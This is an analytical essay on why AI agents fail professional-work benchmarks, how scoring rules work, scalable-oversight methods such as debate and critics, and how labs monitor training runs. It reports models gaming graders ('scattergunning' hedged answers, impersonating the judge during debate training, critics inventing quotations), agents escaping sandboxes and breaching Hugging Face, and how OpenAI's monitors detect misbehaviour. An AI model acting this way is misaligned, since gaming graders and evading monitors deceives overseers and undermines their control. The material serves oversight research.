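| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 assignments with 1,789 files | At least 95% of the rubric | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% |
| GDPx | 206, up to eight hours each | Success on a single attempt | Claude Opus 5.5, 12% |
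| GDP.pdf | 100 requests about long documents | Every criterion | GPT-6.1 Sol, 35% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 public tasks from experts' past projects | Full credit | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240, several hours each | Every criterion | Gemini 4 Carbon, 84.2% |

APEX-Agents is in the table because models mostly failed it until this summer.

### Why models fail them

Some models often don't look for the information they need. In the current version of APEX-Agents, the detail that settles a question is often in a message or an old document, and the instructions tell the model that such details exist. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's communications in only about 15% of runs. When Kimi K3 did search, its pass rate was 29.7% higher. Models also have to use what they find.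 Gemini 3.8 Flash searched in 93.1% of its runs, but the Claude models, which searched less than the Gemini models, generally made better use of what they found.

Other failures come from not knowing how the profession works. Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have opened specialised software. Only 3.8% of runs hit the five-hour limit, so running out of time explains few of the failures. Long tasks are hard mainly because they give agents more chances to make a mistake that nobody corrects.

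### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Many of these tests also count a task as failed if the model makes one mistake. If a model meets each of n criteria with probability p, and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, its chance of meeting them all is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 40 |
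|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To get from 54% to 90% on 20 criteria, the model has to cut its errors from 3% to about 0.5%.

The formula exaggerates how much the scoring rule lowers a score, because real criteria aren't independent. When Surge AI launched GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria and passed 25% of the tasks. If each task had 11 independent criteria, it would have passed only about 5%. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain tasks, as they would be in the snack company deal, where one unread email makes several figures wrong but doesn't affect other tasks.

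The rule can still be harsh. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, the model has to identify which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders, are linked to a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed the task because it listed a related condition as a separate type.

A model with a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would pass 88% of the time if it could miss one, compared with 54% if it had to meet them all. The tax test has roughly this tolerance, since it requires 95% of the rubric. Under the same assumptions, a model that passes 10.8% of attempts would be meeting only about 82% of the criteria. Getting nearly a fifth of the work wrong is unacceptable in tax advice, so most of that low score seems to reflect real weakness.

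The arithmetic also explains how a model can do well on short expert questions and badly on long work. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond but 30.7% on GDP.pdf. If a job had 20 steps, each as hard for the model as a GPQA question, and the model couldn't repair its mistakes, it would complete the job correctly 33% of the time. It is a coincidence that this is so close to 30.7%, but the two scores are compatible. Another difference is that exam questions contain everything needed to answer them. GPT-6 Astra solves 81.6% of Surge's research-level mathematics problems but passes 4.8% of the tax assignments.

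### Safety filters, broken tasks and hedged answers

Some models have safety filters that block help with dangerous requests, and these lowered scores on GDPx in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first if those fields are left out. Its overall score was 9.6%, so its scores in the 11 fields add up to about 106 points. Even if all of those points came from the other eight fields, it would average 13.2% there, and no other model scored higher than it did in those fields. So the filters affect the ranking but don't explain why every model fails most of the test.

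Broken tasks don't explain the low pass rate either. If 30% of GDPx's tasks were broken, about the share OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 5.5 would still have passed only about 17% of the rest.

The results in individual fields are less certain. Every model scored 0 in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above 0 in finance. One company supplied all the law tasks and another supplied all the finance tasks, so an overly strict grader from either supplier could have caused the zeros in its field. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time, which makes this less likely. If lawyers attempted the law tasks without seeing the answers, their scores would show whether the law grader is too strict.

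Scores on other tests of legal work vary widely. Gemini 4 Argon scores 76.7% on the law tasks in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, 46.0% on Snorkel's legal test, and 27.4% on Harvey LAB, which has 1,749 tasks written by attorneys. None of these tests can serve as a general measure of how well models do legal work.

Scoring rules can also make a model look too good. In July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". The rubric checked whether the right answer was present and did not penalize wrong ones beside it. A client who receives two valuations still has to work out which is right. In some tasks, however, hedging was reasonable because the question was ambiguous.

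Mercor corrected both problems in version 1.1. Its experts audited the tasks three times and added missing information to the project files, and a new judge gives no credit for hedged answers. This rule lowered some older models' scores by over 20%. However, the new judge wrongly failed 8.0% of items in a hand-labelled sample, up from 5.3%. Under all-or-nothing scoring, even a judge that wrongly failed just 1% of criteria would reject flawless work on a 20-item rubric 18% of the time.

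Surge, Mercor, Snorkel and the companies behind GDPx's tasks all sell data for AI development, so they benefit when models fail a test in ways that more data might fix. On GDP.pdf, at least, an outside group, Artificial Analysis, ran the test itself and got a similar result, with the best model passing 33.4%.

### How long the gap lasts

Scores on the two tests with the longest records have risen quickly, but both tests have changed along the way.

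| Test | Version | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Original, 480 tasks | 24.0% (January 2026), 43.5% (July) |
| APEX-Agents | 1.1, 240 tasks | 68.6% (September), 84.2% (November) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Paper, 152 public tasks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Earlier leaderboard, 147 public tasks | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | v1.1, 122 public tasks | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

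The July figure comes from Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Mercor says the clearer tasks in version 1.1 raised scores overall, so better models don't account for all of the rise from 43.5% to 68.6%. The gains within each version are a better guide to how much the models improved. Scores rose about 20 points in six months on the first version, then 16 points in less than three months on the second.

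The 84.2% on Mercor's leaderboard is probably the rate of complete passes, although Mercor's website describes the main measure as the average share of criteria met, which would make high scores much easier to get. Eight of the nine scores listed for individual professions correspond to a whole number of passes out of 320, which is the total that four runs of 80 tasks would produce. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* is a separate implementation, and its results aren't comparable with Mercor's. Its best score is 59.1%, from a different model.

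Two models appear on both leaderboards for Agents' Last Exam. On the earlier one, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. On v1.1, they scored 43.4% and 42.6%. Their percentages rose mainly because the test got smaller, as would happen if the maintainers had mostly removed tasks that both models failed. Opus 5.5 passed about 56 tasks on the earlier version and about 53 on v1.1, while GPT-6 Astra passed about 50 and then about 52. Models have also improved. On v1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, both using Codex.

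Several other gaps have narrowed quickly. On DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 22% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 48.3%. Mercor introduced an accounting test in July, commenting in *Model releases* that no frontier model could "reliably close the books". By November, the best score was 71.5%. Surge's ComplexConstraints leaderboard now shows 70.8%, compared with the 40.4% that Mehta and colleagues reported in June. The best score on GDP.pdf has risen less, from 25% for GPT-5.5 to 35% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

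All-or-nothing scoring makes some of these rises look sudden. If a task has 20 independent criteria, raising the success rate on each from 95% to 97% lifts the pass rate for the whole task from 36% to 54%. Developers can also buy training tasks for the same professions from the companies that make the tests, and Mercor's own experiment suggests this training works. A low score in late 2026 is therefore a poor reason to expect a low score in late 2027. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, one creator of Agents' Last Exam said it should have been called "Agent's First Exam".

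### What to write now, and what it costs

An expert who wants to stump a model would do better to start from a finished project than to look for the most obscure fact in the field. The linguist who struggled to stump GPT-5 might give the model 30 hours of field recordings, two colleagues' conflicting transcriptions and a year of the team's emails, and ask for the dictionary entries for verbs of motion. In one email, the team agreed to change how it spells a vowel. A model that missed that email would get dozens of entries wrong, no matter how well it answers questions about linguistics.

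A second expert still needs to solve the task blind, working from the files alone. The author shouldn't add trivial criteria to make the task look harder. Doubling a rubric from 20 to 40 items cuts a pass rate from 54% to 30% without making the work more difficult. Reporting the average share of criteria met alongside the pass rate makes this padding visible.

Such tasks are expensive. Suppose an expert spends 8 hours doing the work and 8 writing the instruction and rubric, a second expert spends 8 on a blind solve, and a reviewer spends 4. At Mercor's average of $111 an hour, this costs about $3,100. If three professionals also spend two weeks producing the project files, the files cost about $26,600, or $1,800 per task if 15 tasks share them. The total of $4,900 per task is well above the usual price, and nearly twice what the linguist's short questions for GPT-5 would have cost at $4,000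 a week.

Confirming that a task stumps a model costs extra because it takes many attempts. A model that passes a task 20% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about half the time. Tamindir gives an average cost per GDPx task of $51.41 for Opus 5.5 and $16.29 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If each attempt cost that much, 64 attempts would cost about $3,300 with Opus 5.5 and $1,000 with Gemini 4 Carbon.

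Requests in the style of GDP.pdf take less work to create than tasks set in a simulated office, because each needs only one document from the expert's own work. The best model still fails 65% of them.

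## Grading work that the expert could not have done

Most of the workplace tasks that models still fail come from finished projects, so graders can compare the model's work with a professional's. Grading gets harder when no available expert could have done the work. The laboratory still needs a score to train the model, and training reinforces whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

Suppose a client asks whether to sue a supplier, and a model writes eight memos. Three advise settling, citing an obscure ruling that ruins the client's case. The other five miss the ruling and recommend suing. The lawyer who grades the memos reads the ruling, wrongly decides it doesn't apply, and fails the three memos as too timid. As with the faulty answer key for the Lisbon flats, training then makes the model less likely to use such rulings, even though the lawyer graded honestly.

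Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which means supervising a system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. Most of their proposals rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

### Producing an answer and checking it

A proof can take a mathematician years to find, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person then only has to make sure the theorem in the file is the one they wanted to prove. Good tests do something similar for software. Someone who couldn't write a program to plan delivery routes can still check that each route reaches every address and is shorter than the old one.

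Even when nobody can check a whole answer, someone may be able to check whether it contains a particular error. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) contrast checking an entire 50-page proof with checking whether one disputed step follows from the previous one. They call evidence of a specific error a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction. The checker needs to read only the relevant excerpt. A valid witness proves that the answer is wrong. If nobody finds one, the answer has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong.

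Little of a legal strategy can be checked directly. A clerk can confirm that a case exists and says what the memo claims, but no excerpt can prove that the client should have settled. The outcome also depends on the other side and the court, and nobody can hold the trial again with a different strategy. In a long report, the worst fault may be an omission. A reader who checks a forty-page market analysis sentence by sentence could find every sentence true and approve it, even though the analysis ignores a competitor that is about to halve its prices.

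### Splitting the judgement into small criteria

Rubrics split one hard judgement into many easier ones. Using them assumes that the expert can list in advance what matters, and that work which meets every criterion is good as a whole. Surge's gains on ComplexConstraints show that training on rubrics can work when experts know what a good answer contains.

Splitting a grade into separate criteria still leaves a few that need difficult judgement, and model judges are less consistent on those. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports that three AI research tools wrote on 65 questions about AI research. The judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria. They disagreed on 14–15% of the criteria about listing things or going into depth, but on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. One judge found a clear difference between the two best tools and the other didn't.

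A developer can also divide the judgement among experts, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes for questions that no single expert can answer. If a crack in a bridge has four possible causes, a corrosion specialist may not know the cause but may be able to rule out corrosion. The paper derives an estimate of a model's accuracy from partial answers like this. In the simplest case, a question has K options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the model chooses the ruled-out option on a share q of the questions, its accuracy is

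1 − (K − 1) · q

With four options and a q of 10%, the accuracy is 70%. The simple formula overestimates accuracy if experts mostly rule out obviously wrong options, because a strong model rarely picks those. It also needs a list of options that includes the right one, which a legal memo doesn't have.

The main weakness of splitting is that someone who couldn't have done the work may not know what belongs in the rubric. For example, the lawyer who misread the ruling would never have written a criterion that gave credit for using it.

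### A model that points out errors

A critic is a model that looks for mistakes in another model's answer, so the grader can check the critic's objections instead of searching alone. This helps only if the critic finds errors the grader would have missed and the grader can tell real errors from invented ones. By 2024, researchers had found that critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, but that critics also reported flaws that weren't there.

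In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. They used programming problems and abstract grid puzzles with known solutions, which were hidden from the judge. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 29% of the puzzles, judged answers by Opus 4.6, which solves about 60%. For comparison, the judge also heard the answering model defend itself without a critic. In three of five pairings, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from approving fewer wrong answers, which is especially useful in training because approving a wrong answer rewards it. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

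The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer less often once it had the critic's assessment to summarise. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the test needs problems whose answers someone already knows.

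The evidence on people is less encouraging. In the human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants did no better when they saw opposing arguments, or when a model guided their research, than when they just questioned the model. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Some arrangements may still work, since results also depend on the reviewer's expertise and on how the reviewer and the AI interact. But a laboratory can't assume that an expert with a critic will judge better than the critic would alone.

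### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. The method depends on a lie being harder to defend than to refute. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but much less when everyone had the same information.

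The strongest recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. Each debate had three steps:

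1. The model solves a problem and presents its solution.
2. The same model, now acting as a critic, responds to the solution within a word limit of 50 to 150 words.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

When the researchers left out the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%.

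With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed this share of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a lab with no answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic can also fool the judge. Without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every debate. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution, although giving the solver a chance to reply helped. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it learned slowly. They think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also don't know whether the benefits extend beyond mathematics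 to work with no clear right answer.

Debate can also help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

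A score of 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are so small that the difference between the two final scores could easily be chance. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total, so a laboratory that kept only those would have to pay for nearly four judgements to get one.

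*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which models cooperate instead of competing. Two models that have given different answers look for the specific claim they disagree on, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and decides. On difficult exam questions, this judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could change its answer.

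However, the judge contributed very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, although more than a third were wrong. The test included only questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. On those questions, the better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so trusting that model alone would have worked slightly better than the whole procedure. One pair did better with discussion (67.6%) than its better model did alone (64.9%), but the other pair did worse (56.5% compared with 64.4%).

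Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models try to find the truth. Two models that shared a false belief, or a reason to mislead, could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would probably accept it. The method helps combine the models' knowledge, but it gives a weak judge little control over them.

### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Another approach accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to keep the stronger model from learning them. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a model about as capable as GPT-4 on answers from one about as capable as GPT-2. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model closed a substantial part of the gap in ability between the two, even though it was trained to match the weaker model's answers. A likely reason is that it already had the relevant knowledge from pre-training,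 so the weaker model's answers mainly showed it what the task was.

*Trust Functions* (2026) improves on this by training a filter on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The filter predicts which of the weaker model's answers are reliable, and the stronger model trains only on those. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, the stronger model did nearly as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

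The method needs correct labels, but it is meant for work that nobody can label reliably. A developer could take them from easier cases, but a filter that works on simple contract disputes might not recognise a mistake in an unusual one. Systematic mistakes are also easier to learn than random ones. If every lawyer misreads the ruling in the same way, the model can learn the misreading as a rule. Collecting more labels may not help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites experiments in which adding more of the weaker model's answers eventually eliminated the stronger model's advantage.

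### A model judge in the expert's place

Since experts are expensive and may be less capable than the model, a laboratory might use another model as the judge. But a judge trained on much the same data as the model it grades may make the same mistakes, and so accept its wrong answers. The comparisons of rubric judges showed that even judges from different companies often give the same wrong verdict. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and trained model have similar designs and training data, so their results may not apply to a person supervising a much more capable model.

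Using several copies of the same model as a panel can make grading worse. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate after giving some of them false beliefs. Outnumbered copies gave up right answers 25.8% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered members gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but panels of identical models gained nothing. Mixing models therefore seems worthwhile, though it can't correct a mistake that all of them make.

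It is also hard to find out how good a judge is. Developers usually compare its verdicts with those of experts. If an expert is right with probability e, the judge is right with probability j and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

e · j + (1 − e)(1 − j)

Suppose the experts are right 80% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 80% of the time, and a judge that is also right 80% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes would agree 68% of the time. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts would agree 100% of the time. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that repeats the experts' errors over the perfect one. Agreement with the experts becomes a less useful measure of a judge's accuracy as the experts fall further behind.

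The way out of this circle is to test the judge on work whose quality someone can check independently. Kenton's team did this with mathematics problems, hiding the answers. A developer can also plant errors in good work, as Surge does, or have models make forecasts and wait for the results. But a judge that is good at mathematics may be poor at law, planted errors cover only the mistakes somebody thought of, and a forecast about a lawsuit can take years to resolve.

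### Watching the training run

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using oversight protocols of this kind in production. Laboratories do use programs and models to monitor a model's behavior during training as well as its scores.

OpenAI described its system for detecting misalignment on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's layers. For much of OpenAI's activity outside frontier training, small programs first scan a model's internal activity for warning signs. Frontier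 training runs skip that step and go directly to a model that reads the agent's reasoning, conversations and tool use. This model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, running code if necessary.

OpenAI tested the system on a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It says the system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already understood that incident when it ran the test. In September, however, the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had found a way onto the live internet, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

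OpenAI also tracks how often the monitors flag misbehaviour during training, and uses this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run, according to *How we measure alignment*. It acknowledges that the monitors may miss some misbehaviour. They work better when a model writes out what it intends to do, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Gizmodo reports that OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

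The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It can catch a model that impersonates the judge, but it would not flag a memo that overlooks the ruling by mistake.

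## Measuring ability when experts cannot write the test

A lawyer who misreads the decisive ruling can't grade memos that cite it or write a sound exam question about it. Companies still have to find out what their models can do. The Decoder reports that scores on coding tests such as SWE-Bench Pro influence whether and how a company releases a model. The scores are also used in OpenAI's safety assessments under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities.

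Safety thresholds need the strongest tests, because the company wants to show that a model can't yet do something. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because of what the models might know about biological and other weapons. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous.

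Another of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that Anthropic asked researchers whether Claude met this threshold, and they said no. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses. But they can disagree about what "fully automate" means, and Anthropic can't apply their opinions to the next model the way it can rerun a test.

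### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a model passes all 50 tasks in a test. If its true pass rate on such tasks were 94%, it would pass all 50 only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. But the result doesn't measure how well the model would do on harder tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a very good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%. A saturated test gives only a lower bound on ability, so a company can't use it to show that its model is still below a threshold.

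Even the lower bound depends on the test being sound. OpenAI's audits of coding tests found that faulty tasks can make scores too low or too high. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. If enough tasks let incomplete work pass, a high score doesn't establish that the model can do the work.

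Ho and colleagues get around part of the problem by putting many tests on one scale. Two students who sat different exams can be compared if enough other students sat both, and the same applies to models. This lets researchers follow progress over years, even though each test is useful for only a short time. The method can't place a model on the scale if it gets full marks on every available test.

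### Models that write the questions

Marro and colleagues describe four conditions, at least one of which holds once ordinary tests stop measuring progress:

- People can't reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- Nobody can practically verify the answer key, even if a model proposes one.
- Nobody can judge a whole answer.
- Nobody can tell a hard question from an ambiguous or faulty one.

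Experts can still write tasks that the best models usually fail, as GDPx and similar workplace tests show. The claim that people can no longer reliably write and verify hard enough questions therefore seems too broad, though it is closer to the truth for short questions with a single right answer.

Their method keeps people in the process but gives them a much smaller job:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model looks for faults in both, and the question enters the test only if no fault stands up.
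2. A second model answers the question. The model that wrote it must either accept the answer or point to a specific error, or to a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
3. If the two disagree, they can argue for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, a person rules on that one claim.

Suppose a long proof relies on n² + n + 41 being prime for every whole number n. A critic only has to point out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without understanding the rest of the proof. If no critic finds an error, the answer counts as correct, even though it may be wrong.

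The method resembles debate as a way of training models, but here the results go into a ranking. The chance that a model gives an answer that survives is

Pr(success) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. β is the strength of the model answering the question. α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, which covers both setting hard questions and spotting errors in the answers. δ is how much harder this question is than that model's typical question. If β is 1 and α and δ are both 0.5, then β − α − δ is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. A model with a β of 2 would succeed on the same question 73% of the time.

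A program estimates all these numbers together from the record of wins and losses, so a question's difficulty depends on which models fail it. An answer can survive criticism because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error. The program can't separate these cases, so α combines the two skills.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, giving 352 questions and 2,464 answers. Scores calculated from some of the questions predicted which model would win on the others 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking also correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

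The correlation is not very impressive, because almost any mathematics test would put GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. The four strongest models, which are the ones saturated tests can't separate, formed a cluster at the top. Many of the questions were also ordinary university exercises, such as deriving the standard relation between a surface's number of holes and its Euler characteristic. The experiment therefore tested the method mostly on answers that a mathematician could still have checked in full.

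Human judging took about 90 hours. In the main run, people ruled on only 61 claims, because the models' votes settled the rest. This limits the human work, but a mistake shared by all the voting models never reaches a person. Contradictions between surviving answers provide a partial check. Two surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other in 4.2% of cases, so at least one was wrong. For pairs of frontier models, the rate was at most 0.4%. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they shared a misconception.

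The most encouraging result is that the ranking hardly changed when GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, even though GPT-3.5 was by far the worst at answering the questions. People may also be able to judge specific claims about models much better than themselves, at least in mathematics.

The method still has a ceiling, because a question gets in only if its author's own answer holds up. The questions therefore can't get much harder than the best question-writer can answer. On the question in the example, a model with a β of 5 would succeed 98.2% of the time and one with a β of 6 would succeed 99.3%, so it would take many questions to tell them apart. If one model pulled far ahead of the rest, no other model could find its mistakes or write questions that it failed.

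Outside mathematics, the method works only where a short excerpt can prove an answer wrong, as in much of programming. Marro and colleagues haven't tested it on policy analysis, ethical reasoning or creative writing, and they leave open whether it would work there.

### Tests that don't need an answer key

Epoch AI suggests several other ways to keep testing models, two of which still rely on people being better than the model at something. One of these is to use images. Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA flat pack, then asked models which assembly step first used each piece. The best models got about 40% right. A person could probably finish the exercise in well under half an hour, and one person can invent a test like this in a week.

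The other approach is to use longer tasks, such as a series of card games in which a player has to improve from one game to the next. Both approaches delay the problem, though perhaps not for long. On one test of how well models keep track of a large amount of text, one new model, Claude Mythos, raised the best score from under 40% to 80%.

Open problems can test a model even when no one knows the answer. Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. A solution is strong evidence that a model can do something those people couldn't. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the problem may be far too hard or have no solution of the kind requested. Such problems are therefore better for showing that a model has an ability than for showing that it lacks one, and a safety threshold requires evidence that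 it lacks one.

An optimisation task asks for the best result a model can achieve, such as the fastest program, and sets no pass mark. METR used one, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare models with people by cost. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

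METR then calculated the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human costs are very uncertain because they come from a model's estimates of the work involved and interviews with two contributors. But the scale can also measure much better models, and a developer can rerun the task for years.

A similar task can measure how much a model helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison didn't require anyone to know the best possible program. However, it was a pilot on a single task, and speeding up a program is unusually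 easy to score.

Epoch AI proposes evaluating hard-to-score work through institutions where people already judge one another. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded models' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. A model could also submit a paper to a conference, an article to a law review or a story to a competition. These standards predate the models, and nobody designed them to make a model look good or bad. But yearly competitions produce results slowly, and their judges have the same limits as other experts.

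An employer can also test models against its own standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its overall index of ability. This is direct evidence only about Epoch AI's work, so a hospital or a bank would have to run its own test.

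### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's best-known measure puts models on a scale of human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

Pr(success) = σ(k · log₂(h / t))

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 0.7. The model then has a 50% chance on a task that takes a person 16 hours, and about an 80% chance on one that takes four.

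The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a model doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

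To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

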